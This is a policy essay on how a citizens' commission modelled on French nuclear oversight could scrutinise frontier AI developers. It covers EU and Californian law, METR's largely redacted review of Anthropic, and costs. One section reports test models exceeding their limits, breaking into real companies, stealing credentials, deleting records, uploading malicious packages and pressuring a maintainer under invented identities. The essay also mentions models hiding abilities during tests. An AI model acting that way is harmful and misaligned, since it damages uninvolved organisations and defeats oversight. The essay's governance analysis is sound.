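The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must also keep technical documentation ready for the Office. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training data.

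A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. They only have to publish summaries, and only when doing so helps to manage the risks. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

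The Act also provides for an advisory forum, with members from industry, academia and civil society, which must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The forum somewhat resembles a commission, but it advises on the Act as a whole and has no right to question a developer about a particular model.

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way the state implements it to affect AI governance well beyond California. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must describe the kind of material they redact and explain why. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within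 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

These incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so residents will learn of them mainly through an anonymised annual summary. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

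Anyone in France can question EDF and get an answer, but neither the European nor the Californian law gives people that right with AI developers. Officials can request more information, and in Europe they can require developers to provide it. Everyone else depends on what developers publish, what employees leak, or what invited evaluators are allowed to publish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

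AI models increasingly help build their successors. If this speeds up research enough, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how close the company was to that threshold.

According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

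METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

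With a range that wide, a reader would want to know what persuaded METR that the answer was near two. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Under the terms set out in the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

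The public therefore received METR's conclusions and had to trust its judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could accelerate other developers. This is a better argument than ordinary business secrecy, because anyone worried about the pace of AI research should hesitate to publish material that could speed it up. Sharing secrets with evaluators also has risks. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and in May others probed its systems, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic alone decided which material its reason covered, in a report on its own conduct. The experts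 who reviewed Fessenheim also had to keep some documents confidential, but the operator had to explain each refusal, and the regulator received copies of the exchange.

The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that point. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

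In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and suspected that this was too high, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

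In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to the models it expected to build, not to METR's findings about existing ones, so it is unclear how much the review contributed.

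Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) gives three reasons: developers could learn from one another's methods, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, and METR could do little about it. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Elected officials would then see the evidence, but they might still keep it from the public.

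### Tests that broke into real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests, and in 141,006 test runs it found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

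All three began as capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway.

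In the second, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent software package. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there. To get one, it looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for the number, then used a disposable email service instead. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

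In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had been able to reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and they might never have known without Anthropic's search.

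Gathering transcripts for METR to investigate led Anthropic to find a fourth case in August, before METR had read any of the files. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the company's first search had missed those transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of "alignment", meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the internet was real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's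 decision to stop had been a hopeful sign in July, but it looked less reassuring after the model kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own words.

Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting itself and for releasing the Mythos 5 transcript. But in July it was explaining its own accident, and its first explanation was more favorable than the corrected one. METR has an agreement to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

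Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, though the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. METR's first scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents attacking third parties.

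The people harmed had no part in any of this. Residents near Fessenheim know the plant is there and can read its emergency plan, but the security company did not know anyone was testing Mythos 5. California's reporting duty does not clearly cover such cases. For a model that escapes control, the definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. None of the known break-ins seems to have reached that level, so the law probably did not require the developers to disclose them, though data breach laws may have.

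### Choosing a yardstick

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment before seeing it. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), the inverse of their geometric mean. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a developer can calculate it with little computation for any model whose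 probabilities are available.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. A model can become much better at hacking this way without predicting ordinary text any better, so the limit could leave the most dangerous improvements untouched.

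Kaplan's objection is strong, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, has an interest in which limit the industry adopts. METR's work supports the objection, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. The alternatives also have problems. The benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum and further progress no longer shows.

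The choice of text also affects the result. A model's perplexity can differ greatly between news articles and computer code, so whoever picks the text partly decides which model reaches the limit first. Fessenheim's experts raised a similar point when they wanted the reactor vessel's remaining life expressed in neutrons instead of years. An outsider can follow either argument without being able to build a reactor or a model. But so far the two companies have argued about the AI limit largely between themselves, though it would affect everyone.

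### Members of the public as testers

The public takes part in AI evaluation mostly through red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The best-known exercise took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, where about 2,200 people attacked eight language models from several companies in more than 17,000 conversations. They got models to state false facts, make arithmetic errors and reveal information they should have kept secret. The organisers published a report in 2024 and later released data.

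*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a later, larger public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and the contest showed that no tested agent was safe from a determined attacker. The competition was public mainly in the sense that anyone could enter, since the prize money drew people who were good at attacking models.

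Singapore's government tried something closer to lay testing in late 2024. It recruited people from nine Asian countries, many with backgrounds in languages and culture, to look for bias in four models. They found stereotypes in both English and regional languages, some of them in answers to ordinary questions. An engineer in California could easily have missed these, for much the same reason that reactor specialists had not thought about an oil spill in the harbour at Gravelines.

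In all three exercises, the organisers chose the tasks and the participants saw only the model's answers. None of them could read a developer's internal test results, ask why it had released the model, or require it to fix the problems they found.

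## What a commission with these powers could add to AI evaluation

Members of a French commission are in nearly the opposite position to the public testers in Las Vegas and Singapore. They cannot test a reactor, but they can ask for documents, order a study, give a formal opinion and question the operator in public. An AI commission could have the same four powers, though some would be more useful than others.

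Nobody seems to have proposed a commission like this for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the International Atomic Energy Agency, national regulators, liability for accidents and incident reporting, but the review doesn't mention local commissions. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), despite its title, is about the nuclear industry's own use of AI.

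Other proposals would give citizens a role in AI in different ways. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls for local AI councils and public audits. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to the systems a city uses in public spaces. Residents would help set the agenda and commission the systems, auditors would have technical access, and the city would record its reasons and pay for participation. The council proposed in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* would go further than any French commission. Its randomly selected citizens would choose a few "constitutions" (documents that set out how a model should behave), and developers would have to adopt one to win federal contracts.

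The city and the federal government are customers in these proposals, so they can write conditions into a contract, but a commission that questioned a developer about the developer's own testing would have no contract to rely on. The French record is the best evidence for what such a commission could achieve, though any conclusion about AI drawn from it is an inference.

### Information on request

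A developer required to answer a commission's questions would have to put its reasons in writing. The commission could ask which tests the developer ran but left out of its system card, what it changed after a bad result, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The break-ins of 2026 show that some useful questions take no expertise to ask. Anyone could have asked who checks that a test environment is cut off from the internet, and how. Anthropic and the firm that built the environments would have had to compare what they knew before answering in writing. We can't know whether a commission would have thought of the question, but the one at Gravelines did think to ask about an oil spill in the harbour.

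A right to documents helps little if the documents lack detail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, software that a Dutch municipality uses to automate legal rules. The municipality's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" done before the software goes into use but does not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were rigorous. An ombudsman handling a complaint might therefore be unable to scrutinise the software, and even a freedom of information request might not produce enough evidence for a court case.

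Members of an AI commission, like their French counterparts, would also have trouble knowing what to ask for. A register of tests would help. For each test, the developer would list the date, the model version, the subject, any outside participants and whether it had published the result. French operators have no duty to provide such a register, though one would have helped both the commission at Blayais and the experts at Fessenheim.

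Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as a method that got a model to help make a pathogen, or an unfixed software flaw. But most questions from lay members would be about procedure, and a developer can usually say how long a test lasted and who ran it without revealing the method. Specialists have also begun to agree on what developers can safely disclose. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, which currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

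Information that could help competitors is harder to deal with. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason, and a commission could not have tested that reason any better than METR could. The French rules do not help much either, because the operator decides first what to withhold. It would help to have a public authority that could read the withheld material and say whether the reason was justified.

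### A commissioned study

A commission that orders its own study chooses the question, which matters because developers tend to look for risks they have already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. None of the twelve scored above 10% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk. Most tracked two to four subjects, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores date from December 2025, and developers revise these policies often, but there could still easily be no one responsible for studying a risk outside the usual list.

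Government testing may leave the same gap. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues for independent research that also covers concerns such as privacy and the reliability of information, which evaluations focused on national security omit.

Some of these studies would not need the developer's permission. A laboratory can test a model that is already on sale, just as SEIVA, the liaison body at Valduc, could learn something from lichens growing outside the fence. METR has done this with Chinese models, and three of the fifteen model reports listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* involved no cooperation from the developer. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who probe models without permission can lose their access or face legal threats. To study unreleased models, versions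 without safeguards or the transcripts of internal tests, a commission would need an agreement with the developer, as the Fessenheim commission did with EDF.

A commission would also need experts, and few are fully independent of developers. Even METR relies on the companies for model access and computing credits. In 2026 it acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR was unusually candid to say so, but a commission that hired it would inherit its ties to developers.

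Adan and colleagues show why choosing the question is not enough, using twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing, funding and model access for it never achieved more than partial independence. For a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record that they ran the models. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. A commission that suggested topics for a developer to test would be in much the same position as Kenya's institute.

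With public money, a commission could at least buy its own computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes the related proposal that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. An American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a yearly report on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Neither measure would produce more experts quickly. In France there was never enough paid work to attract successors to GSIEN's ageing volunteers, and occasional AI studies would not provide enough either.

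### What lay members could not check

Lay members would not be able to tell on their own whether a test result was correct. At Fessenheim the commission needed physicists to notice that EDF had given no margin of error for the steel measurements, and an AI commission would need similar help to find a scoring mistake in a hacking test.

They would also be unable to spot a model that behaves differently during tests. Stelling and colleagues list this among the ways AI differs from older industries, since a capable model might hide dangerous abilities. A member who watched a test would probably see a model behaving well and come away reassured, perhaps wrongly. Even Anthropic's researchers had to revise their account of what their models had believed during the break-ins.

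Commission members could ask how large a problem a test might miss. A model that misbehaves in 1% of attempts has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure. Even a model that misbehaves in 3% of attempts would pass about one time in twenty. The Tricastin cancer study had a similar limit, and asking about it did not require training in epidemiology. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards, so the real chance of missing a problem could be higher.

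### The Fessenheim agreement, rewritten for a developer

The 2009 agreement at Fessenheim already covers most of what an outside review of an AI developer would need. In the version below, the commission reviews a company's whole testing programme, and the "authority" is whichever public body oversees AI in the jurisdiction, such as the AI Office in the European Union.

| Subject | Fessenheim, 2009 | Version for an AI developer |
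|---|---|---|
| Parties | Department, regulator, plant and experts | Public host of the commission, authority, developer and experts |
| Topics | Chosen by the bureau with the regulator's support | Chosen by the commission after hearing the developer and the authority |
| Questions | In writing, with copies to the commission and the regulator | The same, with a public list of questions |
| Answers | An answer, a date or a reason for refusing | An answer within 15 working days, or a reason that the authority can check |
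| Confidential material | Experts may read it but not pass it on | The same, and they read it on the developer's premises |
| Experts' opinions | Free, within the legal limits on secrecy | The same |
| Public statements | None outside plenary sessions | None before the report, except to warn people at risk |
| Comments | Ten days for the operator, with no right to change the text | The same, and the report includes the comments |
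| End | Closing meeting of the commission | Closing meeting open to the public |

The Fessenheim contract listed six topics and began with the follow-up to the previous review, which is a good habit to copy. An AI list might be:

- what the developer did about the problems found last time
- how it keeps hacking tests away from real systems, looks for break-ins and informs the victims
- how it checks whether a model recognises a test or hides its abilities
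- how it chose its safety thresholds, and the margin of error around each measurement
- a repeat of three tests on a released model, with the experts running them
- a subject that members choose after hearing from the public, such as how the model treats people who write in a minority language

On the second topic, the experts might ask which employee confirms before each test that the model cannot reach the internet, and ask for the records of the last ten checks. The developer could provide the records or explain that releasing them would reveal a security weakness. The authority would receive a copy of either reply, so it could follow up.

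The changes to the answers clause respond to two problems at Fessenheim. The experts never received the annual waste figures, and a fixed deadline and a public list would have made that gap visible. They also had to report before EDF had finished its main file on the reactor, so an AI review should begin only after the developer has given the experts its latest risk report.

The rule on public statements needed an exception because a test can harm someone who does not know about it. The companies that Claude broke into needed the facts more urgently than any commission did, and it would be wrong for experts to wait for a plenary session before telling them.

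The closest thing to this agreement in AI is the pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received non-public information and the companies' most capable internal models, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. It was also a concession by the companies, since Stelling and colleagues had found that none of the twelve developers promised in its safety policy not to interfere with outside findings.

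Any company could leave METR's pilot without the public knowing. A commission should insist on announcing any withdrawal, though this might make developers less willing to join. EDF signed the Fessenheim agreement alongside its regulator, which was paying half the cost. Without an authority involved, a developer could refuse, and the commission could do little more than publish the refusal.

### What it would cost

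The price of running an AI test varies widely. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a test of hacking ability, cost $197 to run on GPT-4.5 and less than $2 on DeepSeek-R1. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, cost between $43 and $3,272 per model, and Claude Fable 5 was the most expensive. A single run of GAIA, which tests general assistants, can cost $2,829 on a leading model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

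Harder tests cost more to run. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form, cost $125,606 for nine models, or about $14,000 each. Failed runs accounted for 62% of the spending. Newer models often use more computation on each task, which limits the savings from falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking had stayed level or risen, and that it kept many independent and academic researchers out.

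These figures give a rough budget for the six-topic review. Running two tests three times each, because results vary, would cost about $18,000 at roughly $3,000 a run. One harder test at the *AutoformBench* average would cost another $14,000.

Staff would cost more than computing. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and a narrower review might take 20. This kind of work has no published price, so the budget uses $4,000 per person-week, which is modest for the AI industry.

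| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Two tests, three runs each | $18,000 |
| One harder test, one run | $14,000 |
| Experts, 20 person-weeks | $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$112,000** |

If the experts charged twice as much, the total would be $192,000. Even the lower figure is about three times what the French state gives the average commission a year, so a commission on a French budget could not afford the review. A government could, since the sum is small by its standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* counts roughly five leading American developers. Reviewing all five once a year would cost about $560,000, less than half of what France spends on its 35 commissions and their association.

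The developer could cut the commission's costs by providing free computing, as companies do for METR. But computing makes up less than a third of the budget, and the commission would depend less on the developer if it paid for its own.

### Reviews in a fast-moving field

Running the tests would take little time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes a system that ran 21,730 attempts at various tasks for about $40,000 and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The human work would take longer. If members took a month to agree on topics, two experts worked for ten weeks, and the commission then left a little over two weeks for comments and reading before its closing meeting, the review would take about four months.

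This is much faster than at Fessenheim, where the work took about a year and a half, but it is still slow for AI. French reactors change little between reviews, whereas METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025 and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A four-month review that began with the first report would have ended after the second.

A commission could not keep up with every release and should not try, because the six topics are mostly about how a company tests its models, which changes less often than the models do. METR has also moved toward assessing whole companies. Its list includes nine reports on particular models in 2025 but only two in 2026, when it also carried out two company-wide assessments. It designed the first of these to be repeated periodically, whatever the release schedule. French regulators similarly review a whole series of reactors before looking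 at each one.

Under this approach, a commission could never warn people about a dangerous model before its release. That would require specialists with early access and someone with the power to block the release.

### A formal opinion

The best subject for a formal opinion would probably be a safety threshold, the level of ability or harm at which a developer promises to act. Choosing one requires technical knowledge, but also a judgement about how much risk other people should bear, and engineers have no special authority on that.

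Among the thresholds that Stelling and colleagues examined, xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Other companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counted as meaningful. A lay member could reasonably ask why the numbers differ so much, and whether anyone outside the companies had a say. Usually no one did, since almost all the developers scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input.

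Many specialists support taking this decision away from the companies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. The experts may have been thinking of regulators more than citizens, but a regulator could ask for a commission's opinion before setting the thresholds.

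A commission could also track changes in companies' commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without a clear justification. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did, so standards could fall at several companies at once. If a commission asked every developer the same questions each year, it could notice such changes and ask for an explanation.

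The French record suggests that a commission's main benefit would be the explanations it obtains. ANCCLI won few of its requests on the 1,300-megawatt reactors but got engineering reasons for several refusals. AI developers publish no equivalent of the accident probabilities ANCCLI used, so an AI commission would have less to compare.

A commission for AI might also have no regulator to write to. France had a nuclear regulator throughout the commissions' history, and their clearest successes depended on it. At Blayais, questions about the burnt transformers mattered because the regulator could refuse the replacements. An American panel at San Onofre, a closed nuclear power station in California, had a less satisfactory experience. Its former chairman, David Victor, quoted by the National Academies, said the federal regulator provided a great deal of information but often seemed unsure how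 to deal with the panel, perhaps because the panel had no formal authority.

In the United States, AI oversight is weaker than nuclear oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed a proposed framework under which the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate models before release. CAISI would have no power to block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. If even the official evaluator had so little power, a commission's opinion could easily be ignored. The European Union is more promising, because a commission there could at least ask the AI Office to use the powers it already has.

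The objection that advice has no effect without a regulator is mostly right. A commission without one could still publish its opinions and hope that journalists or legislators took them up, as newspapers did with the tritium at Valduc, but this is much less reliable than an authority with a duty to reply.

### A public meeting

A public meeting allows follow-up questions, like the one at Fessenheim about the missing steel. People harmed by a test might gain the most from this. The security company whose systems Mythos 5 entered could ask what the model had copied, whether Anthropic still had the data, and who would pay for the clean-up. In July 2026 METR published a note on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, including the access they would need and how they should share their findings. But the note is mainly about why models act against human intentions, and a victim's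 first questions are likely to be more practical.

Victims can attend only if they know what happened. The FRONTIER Act would help because its definition of a critical safety incident includes three events that count even if they cause no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. If developers had to report such events, an AI commission could adopt Fessenheim's standing agenda item on incidents since the last meeting.

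Attendance would be a problem. Few people go to the French meetings, even where a reactor is visible from the road, and an AI company's testing programme is much more abstract. A commission might do better with fewer meetings, each about a particular incident or decision.

Even a poorly attended meeting could let the developer tell customers and legislators that a citizens' commission had examined its work. *The Right to AI* refers to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from token consultation to real power. A commission with only advisory power would be near the lower end. Critics of the French commissions have made much the same complaint for decades. The danger is probably greater in AI, because where no regulator approves models, the public could mistake the commission for a regulator.

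Some rules would reduce the risk. The commission should never certify a model or a company, and it should take no money from developers. Members who disagree with an opinion should be able to publish their own alongside it. The chair could begin each public meeting by reading out the questions the developer has not answered.

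## Who would sit on an AI commission and who would host it

In France, a plant's location determines which communes have a stake in its commission and which council hosts it. An AI model has no emergency zone, and it can run on computers in several countries at once for users who live near none of them. An AI commission would need another way to choose its members and a public body to host it.

Nobody seems to have set up such a body for AI testing. But officials and campaigners elsewhere have copied the French model, or arrived at something similar, without a departmental council to rely on.

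### Chemical plants and refineries

In France, site monitoring commissions (*commissions de suivi de site*) cover hazardous factories, waste sites and some former nuclear sites, such as old uranium mines. Officials, residents and associations sit on them, as on the nuclear commissions, but the prefect creates them. According to official guidance published by Ineris, the public institute for industrial risks, the prefect can do so with or without a request from residents, associations or elected officials, and may also chair the commission. The prefect issues the orders that bind these factories, so the official who regulates a plant can also run the meetings about it.

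On a commission de suivi de site (CSS), which monitors a hazardous industrial site, the companies and the state's services have their own groups of seats, whereas at a nuclear site they attend without a vote. One residents' representative and six people from the companies attended a 2025 meeting near Bordeaux (CSS de Bassens, 2025).

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, judged the results broadly negative in *Gestion des risques liés aux installations classées pour la protection de l'environnement*. The administration sets the agenda, and the state and the companies pass information down without really discussing residents' questions. Debates stick to nuisances such as noise and smells instead of risks, and some of the commissions that do discuss risks cover only accidents, not long-term pollution. Some commissions have also dropped good practices, such as the plant visits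 that an earlier committee at Port-Jérôme, in Normandy, used to organise.

The auditors drew partly on the views of the regional inspectorates, which find the meetings time-consuming. Nobody has audited the nuclear commissions in the same way, so the gap between them and the audited commissions may be smaller than it looks.

In 2007, the town hall of Feyzin, a refinery town near Lyon, and the oil company Total set up a residents' conference with an independent facilitator and its own budget, paid for by the town and the companies. Residents' interests determine the agenda, and the mayor and the refinery's director always attend. This arrangement fixes most of what the auditors disliked, but only about twenty people take part, and the citizens' representatives struggle to pass on what they learn.

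Rouen has set up a similar body since a 2019 fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant and a neighbouring warehouse. Fifteen volunteers drafted recommendations on how it should work, according to Métropole Rouen Normandie, the metropolitan authority that hosts it. The body began work in December 2024 with a college of citizens alongside officials and experts. At its second plenary, in March 2025, the prefecture responded to the recommendations of a study on the effects of the fire.

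The auditors also looked at fifteen regional bodies that bring together officials, companies and associations to discuss industrial pollution. About half no longer seem active. Most of these bodies borrow their staff from the state's industrial inspectorate, which tends to take them back when its inspection workload grows. In Lyon, the inspectorate cut its contribution from two full-time posts to 0.4 in five years. The body in Provence has 2.8 posts of its own and a budget of about €130,000 a year, close to the €150,000 that ANCCLI says a nuclear commission needs.

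### Romania, Europe and Japan

Cernavoda, a town of about 20,000 people, has Romania's only nuclear power station, and the national waste agency wanted to build a repository in the neighbouring village of Saligny. In 2007 representatives of councils, associations, the plant and the regulator began meeting under a European research project. Baudé and colleagues wrote their study partly because the participants were interested in the French commissions.

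Constantin and Diaconu (2009), who worked for the nuclear research institute that ran the meetings, report in *Prospective Case Studies* that a local councillor, Mariana Mircea, presented a draft statute for a local committee in January 2008. Anyone interested would be able to join. An eleven-member steering committee would run it, under a president who changed every three months. The local committee would have no legal status, and the plant's owner and the waste agency would fund it.

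The plant and the agency refused to become members because their own statutes did not allow it, and the draft failed. French rules would have avoided this problem, since a French operator attends without being a member. The agency still offered to pay for some information work, and both mayors wanted a committee with legal status. But in September 2008 the institute's researchers found that associations were active only occasionally, with no legal status and no coherent plan. Mircea, by then mayor of Cernavoda, thought this too harsh on volunteers who had worked without funding or help from the plant. A member of a local association said that young people stayed away because they feared their employer's reaction.

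The Romanian group had the same mix of members as the French commissions, but no law required councils to create or fund such a committee. Its discussions also turned increasingly to what the plant owed the area, including compensation, heating and a better hospital. These were reasonable demands in a poor district, but they had little to do with checking a reactor.

The commissions' national association tried to spread the model across Europe. On 4 October 2006 it launched EUROCLI, chaired by its own president, to encourage local participation in nuclear matters. The project seems to have faded quickly. ANCCLI's *Rapport d'activités 2010* does not mention it and describes a different European programme, begun with the European Commission in 2008, on applying the Aarhus Convention to nuclear power. The convention is a treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and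 access to justice.

About a hundred people from some fifteen countries attended its first workshop in 2009, and national round tables followed in about ten countries. According to the French embassy, as reported by ANCCLI, one in Sofia on a planned power station at Belene got officials and associations talking to each other. The programme was still running in 2025, when Nuclear Transparency Watch's *Aarhus Convention and Nuclear Roundtable* announced a two-day meeting in Luxembourg, with ANCCLI among the organisers. So the association has exported meetings, which are much easier to arrange than permanent local bodies with members and a budget.

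The Japanese researchers Sugawara and Shiroyama concluded in 2010 that the French commissions rely on surrounding institutions, including cost sharing between central and local government, and other procedures for consulting citizens when a plant is built or expanded. Cernavoda had hardly any of this support.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland, California, has a permanent commission that reviews the police department's surveillance technology. The police submit a draft policy for each tool, and the commission discusses it in public and recommends that the city council adopt, modify or reject it. The police also report every year on how they have used the tools. The commission can only advise, but the council must vote in public after hearing its advice.

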